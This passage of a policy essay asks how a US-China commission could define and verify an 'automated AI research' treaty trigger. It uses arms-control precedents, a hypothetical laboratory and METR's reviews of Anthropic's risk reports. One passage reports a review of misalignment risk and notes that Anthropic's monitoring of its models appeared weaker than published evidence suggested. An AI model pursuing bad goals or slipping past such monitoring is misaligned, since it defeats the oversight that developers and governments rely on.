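Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect was small because developers could continue their research with their previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend heavily on the forecasting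 model, but the explanation is convincing, and it implies that a precise rule about new models does little if developers can do most of the same work with older ones.

Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. But his November proposals are for national legislation, so American lawmakers, officials and courts would settle the meaning of "full" self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticises the essay for relying so little on international agreement. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is much longer than the American lead over China.

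Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going further in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar called on the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Read literally, that ban would already cover some of Anthropic's work, since Claude leads part of the company's research and development. Casar presumably means a more autonomous process, but a law would have to specify how autonomous.

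The *Pacing the Frontier* letter's request for pacing tools is a reasonable first step, because a trigger is not much use if governments cannot act on it. The letter does not specify how far AI development must be automated before anyone uses the tools, or who would decide.

British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself "without human direction", a phrase nearly identical to the one in the invented clause and just as hard to apply. Governments can endorse the principle that humans must stay in control without agreeing on what control requires, but they would have to be more exact if the compact imposed duties on them.

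The international agreements that Lifland recommends as models include a draft published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI and bans research that brings superintelligence closer. These restrictions would apply from the start, so the draft does not need an automation trigger. But the parties would still have to decide which research was dangerous, which poses much the same problem of judgement as "most AI research".

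### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that these produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the technical agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. That November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

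The talks resumed in 2026. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found them hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former officials thought the talks would also help Washington learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

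The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House wrote of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" in both places.

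"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, but researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text did not adopt it. The discrepancy probably matters little while the governments are only exchanging views. If they attached obligations to these texts, one side could argue that the obligations covered ordinary AI systems and the other that they covered only superhuman ones.

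On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But a week later neither government had said publicly what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

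Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence, but did not discuss a specific definition. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship.

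Tying the AI talks to the wider relationship between the United States and China has helped so far, because three summits in one year gave officials deadlines and a reason to agree. But it also means that disputes over other issues could stop the talks. Chinese officials objected to American chip controls at the first AI session in 2024. Two months later, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

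### An incident dialogue with a maritime model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a more permanent arrangement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
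- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases, and representatives appointed by each would lead it. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle physical military uses of AI. Defining terms first makes sense because a government that has promised to report "serious incidents" needs to know which incidents qualify.

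Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence departments signed in January 1998. Under it, officers meet regularly to discuss how to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. The two sides can also form working groups and hold special meetings.

The agreement's record is mixed. It did not prevent an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter from colliding near Hainan island in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Diplomats, rather than the maritime officers, negotiated the crew's release. The two sides discussed the incident at a special meeting under the agreement that September.

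They have never settled the legal question behind such encounters. The United States considers military reconnaissance lawful in another country's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, but China objects to it. In 2014 the two defence departments agreed on rules for how ships should behave when they meet, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. These rules can make an encounter safer even while the two countries disagree about whether the American plane or ship had a right to be there. The maritime meetings have since given officers a regular place to review encounters.

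The meetings have also stopped when relations were bad. Chinese officers did not attend a meeting in December 2020 after a dispute about the agenda. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime agreement supports this to a degree, since the two countries have returned to it after each break. But a gap of a year or more would do more harm under an AI trigger. Less than a year after finding its threshold hard to judge, Anthropic had rewritten it three times.

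None of these proposals would have a consultative commission define an automation trigger, and no other published proposal appears to. Godek and Elmgren come closest, because they want both governments to agree on definitions in a standing body. But their definitions would cover risks and incidents, and the body would have no binding limit to interpret. A developer could also hand most of its research to AI over a year without any single event that either government would have to report.

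## Putting an AI trigger through the commission's methods

The clause invented in the first section brings obligations into force "when AI systems carry out most AI research at any developer without material human direction". Suppose two rival countries have ratified it, and a laboratory in one of them, called Alder here, reports these figures for the past three months:

- AI systems wrote 90 percent of its code.
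- AI systems picked 40 percent of its experiments (400 out of 1,000), and people picked the rest.
- AI systems ran experiments that used 70 percent of its research computing time, with nobody supervising them.
- Without AI, Alder estimates, its progress would fall to a third of the present rate.

The rival's delegation argues in the commission that the obligations have begun. Alder's government disagrees, and each side can defend its answer with the same figures.

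### Eight readings of the same figures

The answer depends on further details. People set the aims of all Alder's projects. AI systems pick the experiments, about 31 a week, but a manager has to approve them. The manager spends 20 minutes on each weekly list, or about 39 seconds per experiment, and rejected eight in the whole quarter.

The experiments that AI systems pick are also larger. Each uses 2,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), compared with 1,000 for each experiment picked by a person. AI-picked experiments therefore used 800,000 of Alder's 1.4 million chip-hours, or 57 percent.

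The table gives the share of Alder's research that AI carried out without material human direction, depending on what the delegations count as direction and how they measure research. A share above 50 percent meets the condition.

| What counts as material human direction | Share of experiments | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a project's aims | 0% | 0% |
| Picking or approving each experiment | 0% | 0% |
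| Picking each experiment | 40% | 57% (met) |
| Supervising each experiment as it runs | 58% (met) | 70% (met) |

The 58 percent consists of the 400 experiments that AI systems picked and ran, plus the 180 that people picked and left AI systems to run. Alder meets the condition under three of the eight readings, and none of the eight is absurd.

AI systems wrote 90 percent of the code, but much of it was for experiments that people had picked. The share of code would settle the question only if "direction" meant directing the programming.

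Alder's estimate of its progress without AI is harder to fit into the clause, because it measures how much Alder depends on AI, not how much of the research AI "carried out". Treated as a share, it would credit AI with two thirds of the progress. If research would stop altogether without Alder's staff, the same method would credit the staff with all of it, and the two shares would add up to 167 percent. Alder's dependence on AI may still be what worries the rival government most.

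### Where the figures would come from

Alder could produce the code figure in minutes, because its software records who or what wrote each change. But the amount of code is a poor guide to the amount of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total output of code only up to a limit. If researchers spend half their time on other work, output can at most double. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as in 2024. Either AI has also sped up their other work, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

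Alder could also log who picked each experiment, but the log would not show whether the AI systems picked well. That matters if the governments want to know how close Alder is to managing without people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI coding agent ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Human experts worked on the same problems with the same computing time limits, and every run used the same coding agent.

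The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, so it typically reached a given score with less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. On this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But if one compares only final scores, the models' results relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration.

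Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem to solve, but models are weaker at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with what human research communities went on to pursue. The agents fell well short, mainly because they had trouble turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. Anthropic asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for safety research. Its Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Owen's report for the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), concluded from early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

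A commission that looked at who picks the next experiment would therefore find more automation than one that looked at who picks the problem, and the word "research" in the clause covers both tasks.

The estimate of progress without AI is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe Alder with and without AI at the same time. Small experiments are possible. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the study compared two AI models on one task, rather than work with and without AI. To check Alder's estimate, somebody would have to take AI away from randomly chosen research teams for weeks, and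 Alder would probably not volunteer for that.

Delegates would also have to specify what AI was speeding up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so research on better methods has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. That research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By the same reasoning, labour would have to speed up more than nine times to produce Alder's threefold gain, so one delegation could give a figure of three and the other a figure of nine for the same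 laboratory.

### An agreed statement in outline

The two delegations could deal with much of this in an agreed statement, using the methods that Buchheim and Ustinov used in 1978 for "tested in an ABM mode" and the ones their successors added in 1985. An outline might read:

> 1. An AI system carries out an experiment if it picks the experiment, runs it and interprets the result.
> 2. A person materially directs an experiment by proposing it or changing its design. Setting a project's aims or approving a proposal unchanged is not enough.
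> 3. A developer meets the condition when experiments that AI systems carry out without such direction use more than half of its research computing time in any three months.
> 4. Tests of finished products do not count, and neither do automatic searches for the best settings within ranges that a person chose.
> 5. If a person takes up a suggestion that an AI system made in the course of other work, the person has proposed the experiment.
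> 6. Before starting an experiment, developers will record who or what proposed it and where it will run.
> 7. In an emergency a developer may start first and make the record afterwards. Its government will notify the other government within seven days and explain what happened.
> 8. The delegations will discuss in the commission any doubt about how these rules apply to a particular developer.

The listed criteria settle the choice among the eight readings. They put Alder at 57 percent, so the obligations begin. But Alder could easily bring its percentage back down. If its staff ordered another 200 experiments of 1,000 chip-hours each, the AI-picked share would fall to exactly half (800,000 of 1.6 million chip-hours), which is not "most," although AI systems would be doing as much research as before. Graybeal warned about this kind of designing around numerical limits. A fixed ceiling on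 AI-picked computing time would prevent it, but would also amend the treaty, because the clause refers to "most" research, which is a proportion.

Alder could also tell its manager to alter one small setting in every proposal and call that changing the design. The delegations could require that the change affect what the experiment tests, but somebody would still have to judge individual cases.

Exemptions remove activities that would otherwise dominate the count. Engineers have long used automatic searches for good settings, and few people would call these searches AI research without human direction. Suppose these searches account for 150,000 of the 800,000 chip-hours. If the delegations subtract those hours only from the AI-picked experiments, Alder's share is 650,000 out of 1.4 million, or 46 percent, which is below the line. If they also subtract them from the total, the share is 650,000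 out of 1.25 million, or 52 percent, which is above it. The outline does not specify which method to use, and two delegations could easily initial it without noticing the gap.

The rule on suggestions serves the same purpose as the rule about missiles passing through a radar's field of view did in 1978. When a researcher asks an AI system to find a bug, the system may end its answer with an idea for another test. Without the rule, a delegation could cite thousands of such remarks as proof that AI was running the laboratory. But the rule would also let Alder have its systems offer ideas only "in the course of other work" while people click on the ones they like. An inspector could look for signs of this, such as researchers who accept nearly every suggestion within seconds, but the outline sets no limit.

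The 1985 delegations were able to ban a whole situation that kept raising doubts because each side could switch off its air defences during a missile test with little trouble. The outline cannot copy this directly, because Alder uses AI in research every day and a ban on that would do far more than remove a doubt. The outline instead bans research that leaves no record of who proposed it. This adds little work, since a well-run laboratory keeps such records anyway, and it makes an unrecorded experiment a breach no matter who chose it. It would not stop Alder from writing false records. This rule also looks less like interpretation than any other part of the outline, because nothing in the clause requires anyone to keep records. Unless the treaty had given the commission the task of writing such rules, a legislature could fairly call this one an amendment.

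Alder would need the emergency exception if, for example, it found a dangerous fault in a model that customers were already using and let AI agents try hundreds of fixes overnight. The Standing Consultative Commission allowed up to 30 days for notice of an unexpected air-defence operation. On TasteVal's trend, the models' efficiency would rise by about 26 percent in that time, so a shorter period makes sense. Notice can't establish that a particular emergency was real, but it gives the other side a date and an explanation to compare with what it already knows, and it makes frequent emergencies look suspicious.

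The last rule covers cases the drafters did not foresee. Suppose Alder's AI systems begin to choose the research problems as well, while its staff keep redesigning individual experiments. Under the outline, people are still directing the research because they change the designs, but many would say AI had taken over the more important decision. The delegations could bring the case back to the commission and revise the criteria. Whether the obligations applied to Alder in the meantime would depend on the treaty's rules for deadlock.

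### Evidence that satellites cannot collect

The 1978 definition worked partly because each side could watch the other's test ranges. Nothing comparable exists for Alder. Satellite images of its data centre give a rough idea of how much computing it can do, based on the size of the power supply and cooling equipment, but they can't show who picked an experiment and often can't distinguish research from serving customers.

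But later treaties supplemented satellites with inspectors, who under New START counted the warheads on individual missiles. Inspectors at Alder could check its records in a similar way. They could choose 50 of the 1,000 experiments at random and trace each one from the first proposal to the result, talking to the people involved. If a tenth of the records were false and inspectors could recognise a false one, the chance of finding none would be about half a percent (0.9 to the power of 50).

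Such a sample tests only the records that Alder hands over. To look for omitted experiments, inspectors would have to compare the recorded chip-hours with what the data centre could have delivered, and ask about the difference. Alder might answer that its customers had used the rest, and inspectors would then have to check the customers' records too. The method is intrusive and would probably catch a large deception sooner than a small one. The same was true of New START's inspections, which the two governments still found useful.

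### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 is the best available evidence of what such access can reveal. METR (2026) first reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but thought the report did not support that conclusion. A central piece of evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which had a small sample and loosely framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed because of its own tests of the model.

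In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) dealt with a different danger, that a model with bad goals would cause great harm. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

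The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read a company's internal account can find weak arguments in it and correct a flattering impression. But the reviewers could not establish from a written account whether the underlying facts were complete.

METR got much closer to those facts in its next study, which did concern automation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the group kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice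 as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Much of the uncertainty came from choices about method. The main estimate, based on an index of test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that published estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks, and that the last increase came when METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released.

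A commission could remove this part of the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on the index, the starting date and the models to include, much as the New START commission fixed how to measure the cover on a Trident missile. That would produce a single estimate, but it would still have statistical error. The 95 percent confidence interval around METR's 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a threshold at 2 would have fallen inside it. A share of recorded computing time is easier to apply because inspectors can count it.

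### Facts that belong to companies

The silos and radars that the SCC discussed belonged to the two governments, so a delegation could in principle get the facts from its own officials. Alder is a private company, so its government's delegate might not know who picked the experiments, and Alder might refuse to help.

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access and kept the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A foreign government reading the published version would see METR's conclusion but only the weaker part of the evidence for it.

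Governments can, however, compel companies to provide information they won't volunteer. International inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention because member countries passed laws to let them in. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full study from Anthropic and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. A country that ratified the invented clause would need an access law like those passed for the chemical convention before its delegates could answer questions reliably. The law could require developers to keep the records and open them to inspectors. A determined legislature can therefore remove the obstacle of private ownership, though doing so would take time and the companies would oppose it.

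### Answers that reveal capabilities

Anthropic said it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A record of Alder's 1,000 experiments would be very useful to a competitor because it would show which ideas the laboratory was testing and which had worked. The United States had a similar worry when it would not tell the Soviets which telemetry channels it needed. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a rival that learned a training method could use it within weeks, while learning a radar's location would not help a rival build a better radar.

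Inspectors applying the outline would need much less information than METR examined, though. They need to know who proposed each experiment, whether a person changed its design, and how many chip-hours it used, but not what Alder discovered. Alder could cover the rest of each record, as the US Navy covered the warheads on its missiles while Russian inspectors counted them. Design changes are harder to check this way, because an inspector can't judge whether a change was material without knowing something about the experiment.

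The governments could instead let a trusted third party read everything and report only whether Alder had met the condition. METR's study came close to this, since METR saw the evidence and published a conclusion, which many American readers accepted because they trusted METR. The Chinese government has no particular reason to trust a Californian non-profit on whether an American company is obeying a treaty, and the American government would feel the same about an institute in Beijing. A team with members from both countries might satisfy both, but then each government would have to let the other's experts read its laboratories' secrets.

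A rival would learn even from a plain "yes" that AI systems can pick most of a leading laboratory's experiments and that the laboratory still finds this worthwhile. The harm depends on what the rival already knows. Anthropic has published how much of its research Claude leads, so at least one leading company thinks it can disclose a figure of this kind.

### Months against years

The SCC needed almost four years to define "tested in an ABM mode". If Jaffe and Sherburn's trend held for that long, the models' efficiency would double 15 times, growing about 33,000-fold. No such trend is likely to last four years, but even in the six months between two of the SCC's regular sessions, efficiency would grow fourfold. Given the uncertainty in the doubling time, the growth could be anywhere from about twofold to more than elevenfold. Final scores would rise by only about a third in the same period.

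Evaluators are already struggling to keep up. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's review of what Anthropic wrote in August about automated research appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the July date for which it assessed the models. By then, according to TasteVal's trend, the leading models' efficiency had at least doubled.

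But a definition does not have to change whenever the models improve. The outline depends on what people and AI systems do, so the question of who proposed an experiment still applies if the models become ten times as capable, though the answer changes. The 1978 definition lasted for the same reason. It listed what a radar did, regardless of how powerful radars were at the time. Anthropic had to keep rewriting its threshold partly because it tried to define a rate of progress, which is harder.

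The outline would go out of date when the work changed. For example, if AI systems stopped running separate experiments and learned continuously, nobody could count experiments or say who had picked one. The delegations would then need a new definition quickly. They need not be as slow as the SCC was over the SA-5. Much of that delay came before the Americans raised the subject, and the commissioners negotiated the 1974 dismantling procedures within a few months once a summit gave them a deadline. But if the two governments took several months to instruct their delegates, they could still be one or two doublings behind.

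### Who gains from waiting

A government whose laboratory is close to the trigger has little reason to settle the definition quickly. While the delegations discuss what "most" means, Alder keeps working without the restraints, and if AI speeds up its research, each month of delay helps it more than the last. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that assumption, a commission that took a year to agree would settle the definition too late for the restraints to do any good.

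Anthropic's own threshold, which depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled, shows how much room for argument there is near the line. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

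METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic already has. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was stalling, and its public statement matched its best estimate. But a government with a strategic lead at stake could have used the same evidence to argue for months that its laboratory was still below two.

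The Soviets stopped the disputed SA-5 activity long before the two sides agreed on a definition. If Alder's government responded in the same way, slow talks would do little harm. It might do so if it feared that the rival would abandon its own restraints, or if it had laboratories of its own to worry about. But the SA-5 tracking was worth little to the Soviets. They wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar, and they kept building it for four years after the Americans objected. A leading AI laboratory is worth far more than that radar was, so the treaty would need to discourage delay, and the two governments would have to agree on how before either knew whose laboratory would reach the threshold first.

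## Powers that would let a commission update the trigger

A commission can use only the powers its treaty gives it. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited strategic warheads from the end of 2012 but relied on START's inspections to check them. START was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the limit applied. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told senators that the new treaty's Bilateral Implementation Commission would help solve this problem well before START expired. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later pointed out that the commission had no power to decide on verification measures. START expired on schedule, and the two countries had no inspections for more than a year, until New START took effect.

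An AI treaty would therefore have to specify from the start what its commission could define and revise, and what would apply while the delegations disagreed.

### Changing a treaty's details without ratification

Some multilateral treaties let their members update technical parts without ratifying each change. The table compares the rule in *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention with two others. One is in *Article 2* of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer (text from the UN Environment Programme, UNEP). The other is a rule in the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) explains in its guide *Conventions*.

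| Treaty | What members can change without ratification | How they approve a change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV | The list of chemicals, and technical or administrative rules in most of the annexes | It passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise the full conference decides, by two thirds if necessary | 180 days after notice of approval |
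| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | The pace of cuts in listed substances, and the ratings of how harmful each one is | By consensus if possible. Otherwise by two thirds of votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Six months after notice |
| SOLAS, Article VIII | Most of the technical annex | It passes unless more than a third of governments object, or governments with at least half the world's merchant tonnage | Usually after 18 to 24 months |

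Chemists can invent new nerve agents, so the Chemical Weapons Convention makes its list of chemicals easier to change than the treaty itself. An ordinary amendment takes effect only if no member votes against it and every member that voted for it ratifies it.

Members first changed the list after attackers used a Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. In October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the list. The Executive Council of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, recommended the change in January 2019, according to the OPCW's formal decision, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). One member objected within the 90 days, so the proposal went to the full conference.

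Russia initially opposed the first proposal and made one of its own. It dropped one group of chemicals from its proposal in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. The changes were to take effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*.

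That is fairly quick for a treaty with 193 members. But if AI models kept doubling their research efficiency every three months, as they recently have on TasteVal, they would become about a hundred times as efficient in that time. The stakes were also lower than they would be for an AI trigger. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so listing the Novichoks mainly meant that members had to declare them and accept strict checks. A new definition of the trigger could determine whether a country's leading laboratory had to slow down.

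Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the cuts in a listed substance, but they can add a new substance only through an amendment that countries ratify. In 2007 they used the quicker power to bring forward the end of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were common in refrigeration. Developing countries could originally have kept production at its 2015 level until 2040. Under UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, they agreed to freeze it in 2013 and end it by 2030, apart from a small amount for servicing equipment. In return, the members promised to cover the agreed extra costs. *Montreal Adjustment*, a chart by the US Environmental Protection Agency, put the cut in developing countries' HCFC emissions at 58 percent.

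An AI treaty could similarly allow the commission to revise how inspectors measure automated research, while requiring ratification to extend the restraints to another activity, such as building data centres.

The maritime rule, called *tacit acceptance*, treats silence as consent. Under the older rule, two thirds of members had to accept each change. IMO members adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to take effect. Most governments probably had no strong objection and never completed the paperwork. The 1995 rules on seafarers' training were also brought in by tacit acceptance. They took effect in February 1997 and let the IMO vet how members trained and examined their crews.

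But governments may refuse to use a quick procedure for a large change. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships for emissions above a limit and put the money into a fund. When members met in October to adopt it, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring governments to accept it explicitly, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

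Some members also thought the fund went beyond the scope of the pollution treaty they were amending. The IMO's lawyers had advised that members could use the treaty for this if they chose, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping association. The members never voted on which procedure to use. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reported that they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. In December 2026 they postponed the decision again, and Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that the measures would now start in 2029 at the earliest.

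### Why two rivals cannot outvote each other

These voting rules would not work as intended between two countries. A two-thirds majority would require both to agree. A change to SOLAS fails if more than a third of governments object, so either country could block it alone. The Montreal Protocol's rule would also give each country a veto if each formed a group by itself.

If a treaty weighted votes by computing power, for example, the country with more of it would win every vote, so the other would not sign. The Montreal Protocol's members dropped a similar rule, which required a majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances. An amendment published by UNEP replaced it with a requirement for a majority in each of the two groups.

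Including other countries would make majority votes possible, but a majority can't make a powerful government cooperate. Two days after the Novichok decision, the same conference voted 106 to 19 for a budget that included money for a team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and China voted against it. McLeish reports that Russia called the decision to create the team illegitimate and that Syria refused the team's coordinator a visa. A government that lost a vote about its own leading laboratory would have at least as much reason to resist.

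The rule about silence is more useful to two rivals. Their delegations could sign a revision that takes effect after 60 days unless either government objects in writing. Each government would keep its veto but would have to use it openly and by a fixed date. A revision could no longer fail just because one government's agencies were still arguing about it, as American agencies did over the word "rapid" in the 1980s.

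### What applies while the delegations disagree

Because each side has a veto, the treaty also needs a rule for deadlock. Suppose Alder, the laboratory from the previous section, works three times as fast with AI as without it. The rival country's best laboratory relies on AI less and works only 1.5 times as fast with it. Once the restraints begin, both have to do their research without AI.

Progress can be measured in months of work without AI. Under the restraints, each laboratory makes one month of progress per month, so Alder's lead stays the same. Without them, Alder makes three months of progress per month and its rival makes 1.5, so the lead grows by 1.5 months every month. If Alder has met the condition, its government gains 1.5 months of lead from each month of stalling. If Alder has not met it, the rival gains the same amount from each month of restraints it brings about with a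 false claim.

The table assumes that the delegations take a year to settle a disputed claim, a technical panel takes two months and an arbiter takes six. The restraints stay off while the panel or arbiter is working.

| Rule for a disputed claim | Lead that Alder's country gains by stalling over a true claim | Lead that the rival recovers through a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| The condition counts as unmet until both governments agree | 18 months | None |
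| It counts as met for three months once one government says so | 13.5 months | 4.5 months |
| A technical panel's finding stands unless both governments reject it | 3 months | None, unless the panel errs |
| A neutral arbiter decides | 9 months | None, unless the arbiter errs |

Negotiators who write no rule for deadlock will probably end up with the first of these. It gives complete protection against false claims, but it lets a government with the leading laboratory keep the restraints from taking effect for as long as it likes. The assumed year may be optimistic, since the dispute over converted American submarine tubes was still unresolved when New START expired. The rival can threaten to leave the treaty, but a withdrawal may suit a government that did not want the restraints.

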